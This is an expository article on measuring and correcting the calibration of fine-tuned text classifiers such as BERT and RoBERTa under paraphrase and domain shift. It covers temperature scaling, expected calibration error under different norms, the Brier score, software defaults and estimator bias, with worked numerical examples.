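# Calibration of fine-tuned text classifiers under semantic distribution shift

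## Confidence, calibration and the kinds of change in text

A text classifier assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, and gives a probability for that class. The classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often it is right. Researchers usually check this on clean data, meaning unedited test text from the same source as the training text. In use, a classifier also receives other text, such as the same opinions in different words or reviews of products absent from its training data. Semantic distribution shift is any such change between training and test text, whether in wording, style, subject or domain. Researchers who study calibration under shift ask how to measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, why a classifier can be calibrated on familiar text but overconfident on other text, and whether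 training that makes predictions more robust also improves the probabilities.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a rule with two thresholds. A platform applying this rule to a content-safety classifier would automatically block texts with high harm scores, pass those with low scores and send the rest to a human reviewer. If the platform blocks texts that score 0.95 or higher but only 75% of them are harmful, the other 25% are blocked by mistake without a reviewer seeing them.

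### From a pretrained model to a probability

Much of this research uses classifiers built from pretrained language models, chiefly BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a Facebook version trained for longer on more text. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tests versions with about 110 million weights each. In pretraining, the model receives a huge amount of ordinary, unlabelled text with some of the words masked out, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the model predicts the missing words well. The resulting network turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that captures a good deal about how the text uses language.

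Fine-tuning adds a small output layer on top of the pretrained network, with one output per class, and continues training on labelled examples, such as thousands of film reviews marked positive or negative. Full fine-tuning updates the weights of the whole network, including the new layer. It is short compared with pretraining. For example, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa for three passes through the training set, in batches of 16 texts, with a learning rate of 0.00001.

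For each text the output layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Take a sentiment classifier with logits of 0.5 for negative, 1.0 for neutral and 3.0 for positive. The softmax gives 7%, 11% and 82%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities where they are.

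Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, 82% in the example. It is easy to confuse with a score for one fixed class, which is what safety classifiers usually output. A message with a harm score of 0.03 gets the label "harmless" with 97% confidence. With only two classes, confidence cannot fall below 50%.

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, but they need not match how often the classifier is right. Labelled text is needed to check whether predictions made with 82% confidence are correct 82 times in 100. The training objective gives some reason to doubt that they are. Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a single text is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. This loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, and it never quite reaches zero. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration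 of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the loss can still fall if confidence rises. This pushes the network towards overconfidence. In an image classifier they trained, test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which test loss got worse. The strength of the effect in their experiments varied with the size of the network and with how heavily training penalised large weights.

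### Calibration and accuracy

Desai and Durrett give the everyday version of the definition. Take 100 texts that the classifier labelled with 70% confidence, and 70 of the labels should be right. Guo and colleagues write the same condition for every level of confidence at once:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Researchers can't check this exactly on a finite test set, because hardly any two texts will have exactly the same confidence. They therefore group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compute each bin's calibration gap, which is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. If 55 of the 100 texts at 70% are right, the gap is +15 points and the classifier is overconfident there; if 85 are right, the gap is −15 points and it is underconfident. Expected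 calibration error, or ECE, combines the sizes of these gaps across the bins into one number.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, whatever the confidence. A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated, or well calibrated but inaccurate. Suppose 60% of the reviews on a site are positive. A program that labels every review positive with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* about any model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input. A classifier that labels 90% of the reviews correctly, with 99% confidence in every label, is far more useful, even though it has a calibration gap of 9 points.

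Real models show a milder form of this. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ranked five general-purpose language models instructed to flag harmful text. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but was right on only 68% of items, compared with 83% for Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate model.

The probability in the formal definition is taken over a population of texts and their labels, so calibration is a property of a classifier together with a source of text. If the source changes, a gap between confidence and accuracy can open even though the model's weights stay fixed. Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to each of 100 film reviews and gets 90 right. Someone then rewords all 100, and the classifier again gives 90% confidence to each but gets 78 right. It is calibrated on the originals but overconfident by 12 points on the rewordings, and testing on the originals could not have revealed this.

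### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for poor calibration leaves the weights alone. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad T > 0$$

Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising $T$ above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and spreads probability more evenly across the classes, while lowering it below 1 concentrates probability on the classes with the highest logits. With the earlier logits of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 82% to 60%, and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 98%. Confidence approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows without limit, and it approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero, provided a single class has the highest logit.

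The predicted class is positive at every one of these settings because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. The exponential function also preserves the order, and all the classes share one denominator, so the class with the largest logit keeps the largest probability and accuracy doesn't change. A negative $T$ would reverse the order, which is why the definition excludes it. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026), who work with $1/T$, proved that among methods that recalibrate by a linear transformation of the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes a prediction. Raising $T$ also never raises the top probability, a result they trace to the 1960s.

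With three or more classes, unlike with two, $T$ can change which of two texts has the higher confidence. Suppose the probabilities are 52%, 24% and 24% for one review and 50%, 49% and 1% for another. At $T = 2$ the top values become 42% and 47%, so the second review now has the higher confidence. If a platform sends its least confident cases to a human, the temperature can therefore affect which reviews that person reads, even though it doesn't change any labels.

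To choose $T$, practitioners pick the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled texts kept out of training. Mattei and Loureiro show that exactly one such value exists as long as the classifier gets at least one of these texts wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the procedure pushes the classifier towards complete certainty, which is bad if the sample was just too small to contain an error. The correction is usually slight. On clean data for three language tasks, Desai and Durrett found best temperatures between 0.99 and 1.39 for BERT and RoBERTa.

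Temperature scaling's weakness is that it depends on which texts are used to fit $T$. Guo and colleagues assume that these texts come from the same distribution as the test text. A temperature fitted on film reviews applies unchanged to every later text, but it is not guaranteed to suit a paraphrase or a hotel review.

### What "semantic shift" refers to

Researchers use "semantic shift" for quite different changes, and the differences decide whether calibration error means anything.

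In one use of the term, semantic distribution shift means new wording with the same meaning. For example, a classifier trained on reviews such as "A delight from start to finish" might be given "I enjoyed every minute of it", which is also positive. A meaning-preserving perturbation is an edit, such as a paraphrase or a synonym swap, that should leave the correct label unchanged. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example from a guard model, a classifier that screens the text going into or out of a chatbot. The model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which amounts to a label of unsafe at 59% confidence. The two sentences have only loosely the same meaning, since only the second implies that something was wrong with the request, but both are harmless refusals and so share the same correct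 label, which is what matters for measuring calibration.

The term can also mean a new subject or domain. Arora and colleagues, for example, use film reviews from IMDB and book reviews from GoodReads, and note that words of praise appear in both while "book" replaces "movie". They call this background shift, as opposed to semantic shift, because the vocabulary that changes has no bearing on the label. In practice, a word's bearing on the label can also change between domains. "Unpredictable" is praise for the plot of a thriller but a complaint about the steering of a car. Classifiers can also make errors with high confidence in a new domain. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that, at a usable threshold, confidently labels most human writing from unseen domains as machine-made.

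Arora and colleagues use "semantic shift" to mean a change in the features that bear on the label, mainly when the text belongs to a class never seen in training. For example, a classifier whose only classes are positive and negative might receive "The film runs 112 minutes and opens on Friday", which is neither. They also include small edits that reverse the label, such as changing "a delightful film" to "a dreadful film". These edits pose no difficulty for measurement because the new label is still one of the known classes.

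Measuring calibration error requires a correct label among the available classes. Reworded text and text from a new domain both have one. A faithful paraphrase keeps the original's label, but people usually have to annotate text from a new domain. The sentence about the running time has no correct label, so any prediction is wrong, accuracy is zero, and the calibration gap equals the confidence. For inputs outside the known classes, Ovadia and colleagues therefore reported how the probabilities were spread instead of using scores that need a correct label.

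Unseen classes are therefore a detection problem, outside the study of calibration error. The task is to tell whether a text belongs to any known class. Arora and colleagues score it by AUROC, which for a confidence-based detector is the chance that a random text from an unseen class gets lower confidence than a random text from a familiar one. With five news categories for training and 36 held back, RoBERTa's confidence gave an AUROC of 78.9%, where random guessing would give 50%. They call this use of confidence a "calibration method", but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier with 99.9% confidence on every familiar text and 99% on every unfamiliar one would reach 100%, even if it got a third of the familiar texts wrong.

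## Expected calibration error under the L1, L2 and maximum norms

Expected calibration error compares average confidence with accuracy over groups of texts, because a single prediction can't show whether a classifier is calibrated. A prediction with 70% confidence is off by 0.3 if the label is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Ten such predictions with seven right labels are perfectly calibrated, yet they are off by 0.42 on average. Lane (2025) surveys 82 measures in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* and points out that scores computed text by text reach their ideal value only when a classifier is always right and always fully confident.

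### From bins to one number

The researcher sorts the labelled test texts by confidence into bins, for example 15 of equal width between 0 and 1. Each bin $b$ has a calibration gap and contains a share $w_b$ of the texts, so $w_b$ is 0.20 for a bin with 200 of 1,000 texts.

One formula covers the usual ways of combining the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_p = \left(\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\,|\mathrm{gap}_b|^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

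The shares add up to 1, so the sum is an average in which a bin with 20% of the texts has 20% of the weight. Raising the gaps to a power above 1 gives large gaps extra influence, and the final root returns the result to the scale of the gaps.

Setting $p = 1$ gives the L1 norm, the plain weighted mean of the gap sizes, which is what most researchers mean by ECE. Setting $p = 2$ gives the L2 norm, or root-mean-square calibration error:

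$$\mathrm{ECE}_1 = \sum_{b} w_b\,|\mathrm{gap}_b|, \qquad \mathrm{ECE}_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{b} w_b\,\mathrm{gap}_b^2}$$

The maximum norm is what remains as $p$ grows without limit. To see why, let $g$ be the largest gap size in any bin that contains texts, and take it outside the brackets:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_p = g\left(\sum_{b} w_b\left(\frac{|\mathrm{gap}_b|}{g}\right)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

As $p$ rises, the $p$-th power of every ratio below 1 shrinks towards zero, so the sum approaches the share of texts in the bins where the gap equals $g$. That share is positive and no greater than 1, so its $p$-th root approaches 1 and the formula approaches $g$, the maximum calibration error. Suppose 4% of texts have a gap of 0.50 and the rest have a gap of 0.01. The formula gives 0.36 at $p = 10$ and 0.48 at $p = 100$, and it approaches 0.50 as $p$ rises further. The limit would be the same if the worst bin had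 40% of the texts.

(Research on adversarial attacks uses the same names, L1, L2 and maximum, for the size of a change to an input. A calibration norm only combines gaps and has nothing to do with the size of an edit.)

Names and conventions for these errors vary between papers. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use L2 for their main definition and describe it as the most common choice. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, describe L1 as the most common, and *V-ECE* (2026) names both as the errors that researchers usually report. "MCE" usually stands for maximum calibration error, but Kumar and colleagues use it for marginal calibration error. They also plot some results as squared errors, without the final square root, so an error of 0.155 would appear as 0.024.

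### A worked example

Three bins are enough to show the arithmetic for a hypothetical sentiment classifier tested first on clean reviews and then on reworded versions of them.

| Test text | Share of texts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.01 |
| Clean | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Perturbed | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
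| Perturbed | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Perturbed | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

On the clean reviews the errors are

$$\mathrm{ECE}_1 = 0.80(0.01) + 0.15(0.02) + 0.05(0) = 0.011$$

$$\mathrm{ECE}_2 = \sqrt{0.80(0.01)^2 + 0.15(0.02)^2} = \sqrt{0.00014} \approx 0.012$$

and the maximum is 0.02. On the perturbed reviews they are

$$\mathrm{ECE}_1 = 0.70(0.15) + 0.20(0.20) + 0.10(0.05) = 0.150$$

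$$\mathrm{ECE}_2 = \sqrt{0.70(0.15)^2 + 0.20(0.20)^2 + 0.10(0.05)^2} = \sqrt{0.024} \approx 0.155$$

with a maximum of 0.20. All three norms rise at least tenfold. The classifier did become a little less confident, since the share of texts in the top bin fell from 80% to 70%, but its accuracy fell much further. The middle bin has the largest gap on the perturbed text, yet the top bin supplies 0.105 of the 0.150 in the L1 error because most of the texts are there.

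### The order of the norms, and a ranking that reverses

In both halves of the example L1 is the smallest figure and the maximum is the largest. This is true of any set of predictions, provided the bins are the same. The difference between the squares of L2 and L1 is the weighted variance of the gap sizes, and a variance can't be negative:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_2^2 - \mathrm{ECE}_1^2 = \sum_b w_b\left(|\mathrm{gap}_b| - \mathrm{ECE}_1\right)^2 \ge 0$$

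L2 can't exceed the maximum either, because an average of squared gaps is never larger than the largest squared gap. Gruber and Buettner use Jensen's inequality to prove the general rule that a higher $p$ never gives a lower top-label error. The norms agree only when every occupied bin has a gap of the same size. On the perturbed reviews, L1 and L2 are close because the gaps are fairly even, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 around their mean of 0.15.

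The ordering applies to one classifier at a time. Which of two classifiers is better can depend on the norm. Suppose model A has a gap of 0.05 at every level of confidence, while model B has a gap of 0.01 on 96% of texts and 0.50 on the other 4%.

| Model | L1 | L2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

B has a lower calibration error than A under the L1 norm, but twice A's error under the L2 norm and ten times A's error under the maximum norm. Which norm matters depends on how the probabilities are used.

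The L1 error suits estimates of total cost. Suppose each wrong label costs a company €1, and a manager uses the classifier's confidence to predict the total cost for 10,000 perturbed reviews. The mean confidence is 0.885, so the manager expects 1,150 wrong labels, but there are 2,650. The difference of 1,500 is the L1 error times the number of reviews. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) argues more generally that the L1 error limits how far miscalibration can distort the expected value of any decision rule with bounded payoffs. If a right and a wrong label differ in value by at most €1, an estimate based on exact confidence levels can't be off by more than the L1 error per text.

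The argument for L2 is that the harm from a calibration gap often grows faster than the gap itself. When someone acts on a text only if its stated probability passes some threshold, a wrong probability changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the stated value and the true one. Doubling the gap doubles both the range of thresholds where this happens and the average loss each time, so if thresholds are spread evenly, the expected loss grows with the square of the gap. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) lists the use of the L1 norm among the problems of ordinary ECE.

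The maximum norm suits users who need a limit on the gap at every level of confidence. If a platform automatically blocks texts with a harm score above 0.95, and those texts are the 4% on which model B is poorly calibrated, an L1 error of 0.030 offers little reassurance. However, the maximum counts a bin with five texts as much as one with five thousand, so chance variation in a few labels can determine its value. A platform that knows its threshold in advance would do better to measure the gap directly among the texts above it.

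### The missing sign

The L1, L2 and maximum norms all ignore the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so they treat 15 points of overconfidence the same as 15 points of underconfidence. But an overconfident safety classifier blocks innocent messages without review, while an underconfident one sends easy cases to human reviewers unnecessarily. A rise in ECE shows that calibration has worsened, but not whether the classifier has become overconfident, which is usually what researchers who study shifted text want to know.

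Mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set restores the direction. It also puts a floor under the L1 error. The overall difference is the weighted sum of the signed gaps, and removing the signs before adding can only make the total larger or leave it alone:

$$|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}| = \left|\sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{gap}_b\right| \le \sum_b w_b\,|\mathrm{gap}_b| = \mathrm{ECE}_1$$

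The two sides are equal when no two gaps have opposite signs, as in the worked example. The clean reviews there have a mean confidence of 0.910 and an accuracy of 0.899, and the perturbed reviews have a mean confidence of 0.885 and an accuracy of 0.735. The differences, 0.011 and 0.150, equal the L1 errors.

*Calibration Error*, Lightning AI's documentation page for this measure in TorchMetrics, a PyTorch library of evaluation measures, includes an example with four predictions in two bins whose gaps have opposite signs. Three of the predictions share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.567, and one of them is correct, so the gap is +0.233. The fourth is correct at a confidence of 0.90, so its gap is −0.10. The L1 error is 0.20, but mean confidence across all four predictions exceeds accuracy by only 0.15, because the underconfident prediction cancels part of the overconfidence in the other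 three.

If a paper reports accuracy and mean confidence but no ECE, readers can still use the floor to bound the calibration error. The L1 error is at least the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence, and the L2 and maximum errors are at least as large as the L1 error. Accuracy and the L1 error also limit mean confidence to a range. A classifier with 73.5% accuracy and an L1 error of 0.150 must have a mean confidence between 58.5% and 88.5%, but these two figures don't show whether it is overconfident or underconfident on average.

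The overall difference cannot replace the binned comparison, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. A classifier that is 20 points overconfident on half its texts and 20 points underconfident on the other half has a difference of zero and an L1 error of 0.20. Lane classes such whole-dataset comparisons as "global" metrics and considers them crude for this reason. They are equivalent to ECE with a single bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that averaging predictions within bins can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, and using a single bin is the extreme case.

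Lane also describes measures that keep the direction of the miscalibration, such as the ratio of expected to observed events. If the event is a correct label, the ratio for the perturbed reviews is 0.885/0.735, or 1.20, so the classifier's confidence implies 20% more correct labels than it produced.

### Top-label and class-wise error

Everything so far concerns top-label error, which uses only the probability of the predicted class. According to Lane, it is the most common form. The other probabilities can matter as much. For example, a moderator may want to read a message that is 60% likely to be a joke if it is also 10% likely to be a credible threat. Kumar and colleagues give the medical example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer.

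Class-wise error is measured for each class separately and then averaged. For the class "negative", the researcher groups all the texts into bins by their predicted probability of being negative, including texts predicted to be another class, and compares the mean probability in each bin with the share of its texts that are negative. Suppose a classifier gives every review 70% for positive, 20% for neutral and 10% for negative, while the true shares are 70%, 5% and 25%. Its top-label error is zero, but its class-wise error is 0.10, the average size of the gaps 0, +0.15 and −0.15.

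Averaging over classes can also make a bad classifier look good when there are many classes. A topic classifier that is always 95% confident but only 80% accurate has a top-label error of 0.15. If there are 100 equally common topics, each predicted equally often, and the errors fall evenly across them, the average class-wise L1 error is only 0.003. This is because each topic gets a probability near zero on almost every text, which is nearly always about right. Gruber and Buettner sum over the classes instead of averaging, which gives an error of 0.30 for the same predictions. Summing can also break the ordering of the norms, because the class weights no longer add up to 1. For example, a two-class model that is off by 0.10 on both classes has an L1 error of 0.20 and an L2 error of 0.14.

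*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) repeats a common view that top-label calibration is the weakest form, and Gruber and Buettner offer a proof that their class-wise error is never below the top-label one. With three or more classes this isn't quite right. Suppose a quarter of all reviews receive each of these outputs:

| Probabilities (positive, neutral, negative) | True shares |
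|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 40% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 70%, 10%, 20% |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 50%, 30%, 20% |

Each class is calibrated on its own, so the class-wise error is zero. For instance, the reviews with a 40% probability of being neutral are in the first two rows, where 50% and 30% of reviews, respectively, are neutral, an average of 40%. But neutral is the predicted class only in the second row, where confidence is 40% and accuracy is 30%, so the top-label error is 0.025 under the L1 norm and 0.10 under the maximum norm. The proof assumes that a class is as frequent among all texts with a given score for that class as among those where it is also the prediction. This holds for scores above 50%, because a class with more than half the probability is always the prediction, but it can fail below 50%.

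A stricter standard, canonical calibration, requires the whole list of probabilities to match the true shares, and it would catch all four rows. Few people measure it, partly because hardly any two texts receive the same list. Work on shifted data has mostly considered only the top label. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) compares five earlier methods for keeping a classifier calibrated when the inputs change, none of which handles class-wise or canonical calibration.

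### The Brier score

Calibration error can be low for a useless classifier, as with the program that labels every review positive at 60% confidence. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures calibration and usefulness together. For the predicted class it is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one:

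$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

The full multiclass version sums the squared differences over all classes. Some researchers then divide by the number of classes and others don't, so published scores can differ by that factor.

The score has a direct link to L2. If all the texts in a bin have the same confidence $c$ and the accuracy is $a$, their mean squared difference is $a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2$, which simplifies to $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. Adding up the bins gives

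$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{gap}_b^2 + \sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)$$

The first sum is the square of the L2 error. The second is what would remain after correcting every confidence to match its bin's accuracy, and it is small only when the accuracy in each bin is near 0 or 1. The program that calls everything positive scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A classifier that is 90% accurate and always 99% confident is worse calibrated, but its score is clearly better because it is lower, at 0.008 + 0.090 = 0.098.

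Lane divides the score further, into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is again the squared L2 error. Resolution measures how widely accuracy varies between bins, which shows how well confidence separates safe predictions from doubtful ones. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. The worked example, with one confidence value per bin, gives the following results.

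| Test text | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0001 | 0.0079 | 0.0908 | 0.0830 |
| Perturbed | 0.0240 | 0.0100 | 0.1948 | 0.2088 |

The Brier score rises by 0.126, of which only 0.024 comes from worse calibration and nearly all the rest from lower accuracy. A worse Brier score on reworded text is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence unless the researcher also reports the score's components. Resolution improves slightly, so the classifier's confidence still separates its better predictions from its worse ones, although that confidence is too high. For real classifiers, whose confidence varies within each bin, this decomposition is only approximate.

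The leftover part of the Brier score is never negative, so the score's square root is an upper bound on the L2 error. Gruber and Buettner recommend this root for comparing a model before and after recalibration, since it varies little with the size of the test set. However, it is a very loose estimate of the error itself. The bounds here are 0.29 for the clean reviews and 0.46 for the perturbed ones, while the true errors are 0.012 and 0.155.

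### Norms and defaults in software

All three norms are available in common software. The Lightning AI page for TorchMetrics 1.2.1 lists L1, L2 and the maximum, with L1 as the default. TorchUncertainty's source code builds on TorchMetrics and keeps the same options. The library's page on class-wise calibration error also lists them, and that metric averages across classes unless the user asks for a sum. The default is L2 in tumourkit, a package from a study of lung tumours. The ECE functions in MAPIE and PyHealth do not offer a choice of norm.

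| Software | Norms | Default norm | Default number of bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning AI (TorchMetrics) | L1, L2, maximum | L1 | 15 |
| TorchUncertainty, top-label | L1, L2, maximum | L1 | 10 |
| TorchUncertainty, class-wise | L1, L2, maximum | L1 | 15 |
| tumourkit | L1, L2, maximum | L2 | 10 |
| MAPIE | No choice | Fixed | 50 |
| PyHealth | No choice | L1 | 20 |

The TorchMetrics page mistakenly omits the absolute value bars from its formula for the maximum norm. As written, the formula takes the largest value of accuracy minus confidence, which is 0.10 for the four predictions discussed above. The page's example output is 0.2333, so the code does take the absolute value.

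For classifiers with two classes, top-label calibration error can differ from the error in the positive-class score. TorchMetrics describes its binary function as a top-label measure, but its example output matches the second measure, which compares the positive-class score with the share of positive texts. Suppose a safety classifier gives a harm score of 0.9 to half its texts and 0.1 to the other half, and that 80% of the first half and none of the second are harmful. The classifier's confidence in its predicted label is 90% on every text and its overall accuracy is 90%, so the top-label error is zero. But the harm score is 10 points too high in both halves, so the binary function would return 0.10. PyHealth avoids this confusion by having separate functions for the top prediction and for class 1.

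## How far a measured calibration error can be trusted

A measured calibration error is an estimate from a limited number of labelled texts, and for a well-calibrated classifier the usual estimate is too high on average. This estimate, called the plug-in estimate, treats each bin's observed accuracy as its true accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has 80% confidence in its label for each of the 20 texts in a bin. On average 16 of the labels will be right, but a particular sample may well have 14 or 18. Either result gives a gap of 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The formula ignores the sign of the gap, so chance differences in each bin add to the measured error instead of cancelling out.

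### The error of a perfectly calibrated classifier

A short calculation gives the size of this bias. Take 15 bins with $n$ texts each and, to keep the arithmetic simple, let both the confidence and the true accuracy be 0.8 in every bin. The number of right labels in a bin follows a binomial distribution, so the observed accuracy varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

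The gap is then roughly normal with a mean of zero, so its absolute size is half-normal (a normal curve folded over at zero), with a mean of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$. The bins have equal weights, so this is also the expected L1 error. The expected maximum error is the average largest value among 15 independent half-normal values, which is $2.05\sigma$.

| Texts per bin | Total texts | $\sigma$ | Expected L1 error | Expected maximum error |
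|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.183 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.058 |
| 2,000 | 30,000 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

The true error is zero in every row. The normal approximation is good even for the smallest bins, where the exact binomial calculation gives 0.070 and 0.180.

When $N$ texts are split equally into $B$ bins, each with accuracy $a$, even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected measured L1 calibration error of about $0.80\sqrt{a(1-a)B/N}$. This error halves if the number of texts quadruples and doubles if the number of bins does.

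The bias shrinks as real miscalibration grows. If confidence is 0.95 and true accuracy is 0.80 in every bin, chance rarely pushes a bin's measured accuracy above 0.95. With 20 texts per bin, the expected measured L1 error is 0.151, compared with a true error of 0.15. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern under the L2 norm, with the largest upward bias for perfectly calibrated models. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, generated artificial test sets from the curves, and compared the measured error with the known true error.

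They also simulated how many examples a researcher needs to tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one. With confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably detecting a 2% error took over 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, a researcher could reliably detect only errors above 10%. An ECE of 0.04 on a few hundred paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a model is miscalibrated.

### Subtracting the noise

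For the squared L2 error there is a simple correction, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}_2^2} = \sum_b w_b\left[\mathrm{gap}_b^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of texts in bin $b$. The observed gap is the true gap plus sampling noise. The cross term in its square averages to zero, so the expected squared gap is the squared true gap plus the variance of the noise, which is $a(1-a)/n_b$ for a true accuracy of $a$. Substituting the observed accuracy for the unknown $a$ makes $a(1-a)$ too small by a factor of $(n_b-1)/n_b$ on average. Dividing by $n_b-1$ instead of $n_b$ corrects this bias exactly.

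If a bin holds 20 texts at 80% confidence and 17 of the labels are right, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0067, which leaves −0.0042. If 13 are right, the squared gap is 0.0225 and the correction is 0.0120, which leaves +0.0105. Over many samples from a calibrated classifier, these remainders average zero, so a negative total is normal. Researchers who want an L2 error can't take the square root of a negative total, so they report zero, which brings back some upward bias. The formula needs at least two texts in each bin, and it is exact only when all the texts in a bin have the same confidence.

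Kumar and colleagues' main result is that estimating a squared error of $E^2$ to within half its value takes on the order of $B/E^2$ texts with the plug-in estimator and $\sqrt{B}/E^2$ with the debiased one, leaving out logarithmic factors. The plug-in estimator needs more texts because each bin adds $a(1-a)/N$ to its expected value, so the total upward bias grows in proportion to $B$. In the 300-text example, this bias is $15 \times 0.16/300 = 0.008$. After the correction, the remaining errors fall on both sides of zero and partly cancel, so their sum grows only with $\sqrt{B}$. Going from 1 bin to 100 therefore multiplies the number of texts needed by 100 for the plug-in estimator and by 10 for the debiased one. Both orders omit an unknown constant, so they can't be used to calculate how many texts to label. In their test on an image classifier, the debiased estimate was much closer to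 the truth than the plug-in estimate with 100 bins, but the results were mixed with 10.

The L1 error has no equally neat correction. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new accuracies around the observed ones, measuring how much the simulated noise raises the error, and subtracting that increase. They call this a heuristic, and it removes only part of the bias because the simulation starts from gaps that already contain noise. In the 300-text example, it lowers the expected error from 0.071 to about 0.042.

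*V-ECE* estimates the L1 error by fitting a recalibration model on one part of the test set and using it to predict whether the classifier's confidence is too high or too low for each text in the other part. If the prediction is "too high", the text's score is confidence minus outcome, and if it is "too low", outcome minus confidence. The estimate is the average score. A wrong prediction can only lower the expected score, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true L1 error. Summing the scores separately for the two groups and dividing each sum by the total number of scored texts splits the estimate into overconfidence and underconfidence.

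The test used two-class classifiers for tabular data, with artificial labels so that the true calibration error was known. Most estimators that reuse the evaluation data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the *V-ECE* variants. However, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default *V-ECE* in accuracy. The test sets had at least 915 examples, so the tie is weak evidence about an audit with 300 texts.

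### Errors inside a bin

Binning also lowers the measured error, because opposite gaps within a bin cancel. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds two equal groups of texts. One group has 92% confidence and 100% accuracy, and the other has 98% confidence and 90% accuracy. The bin averages 95% confidence and 95% accuracy, so its gap is zero even though each group is off by 8 points. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any fixed set of bins, some data have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. On a real set of 25,000 images, they measured an L2 error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

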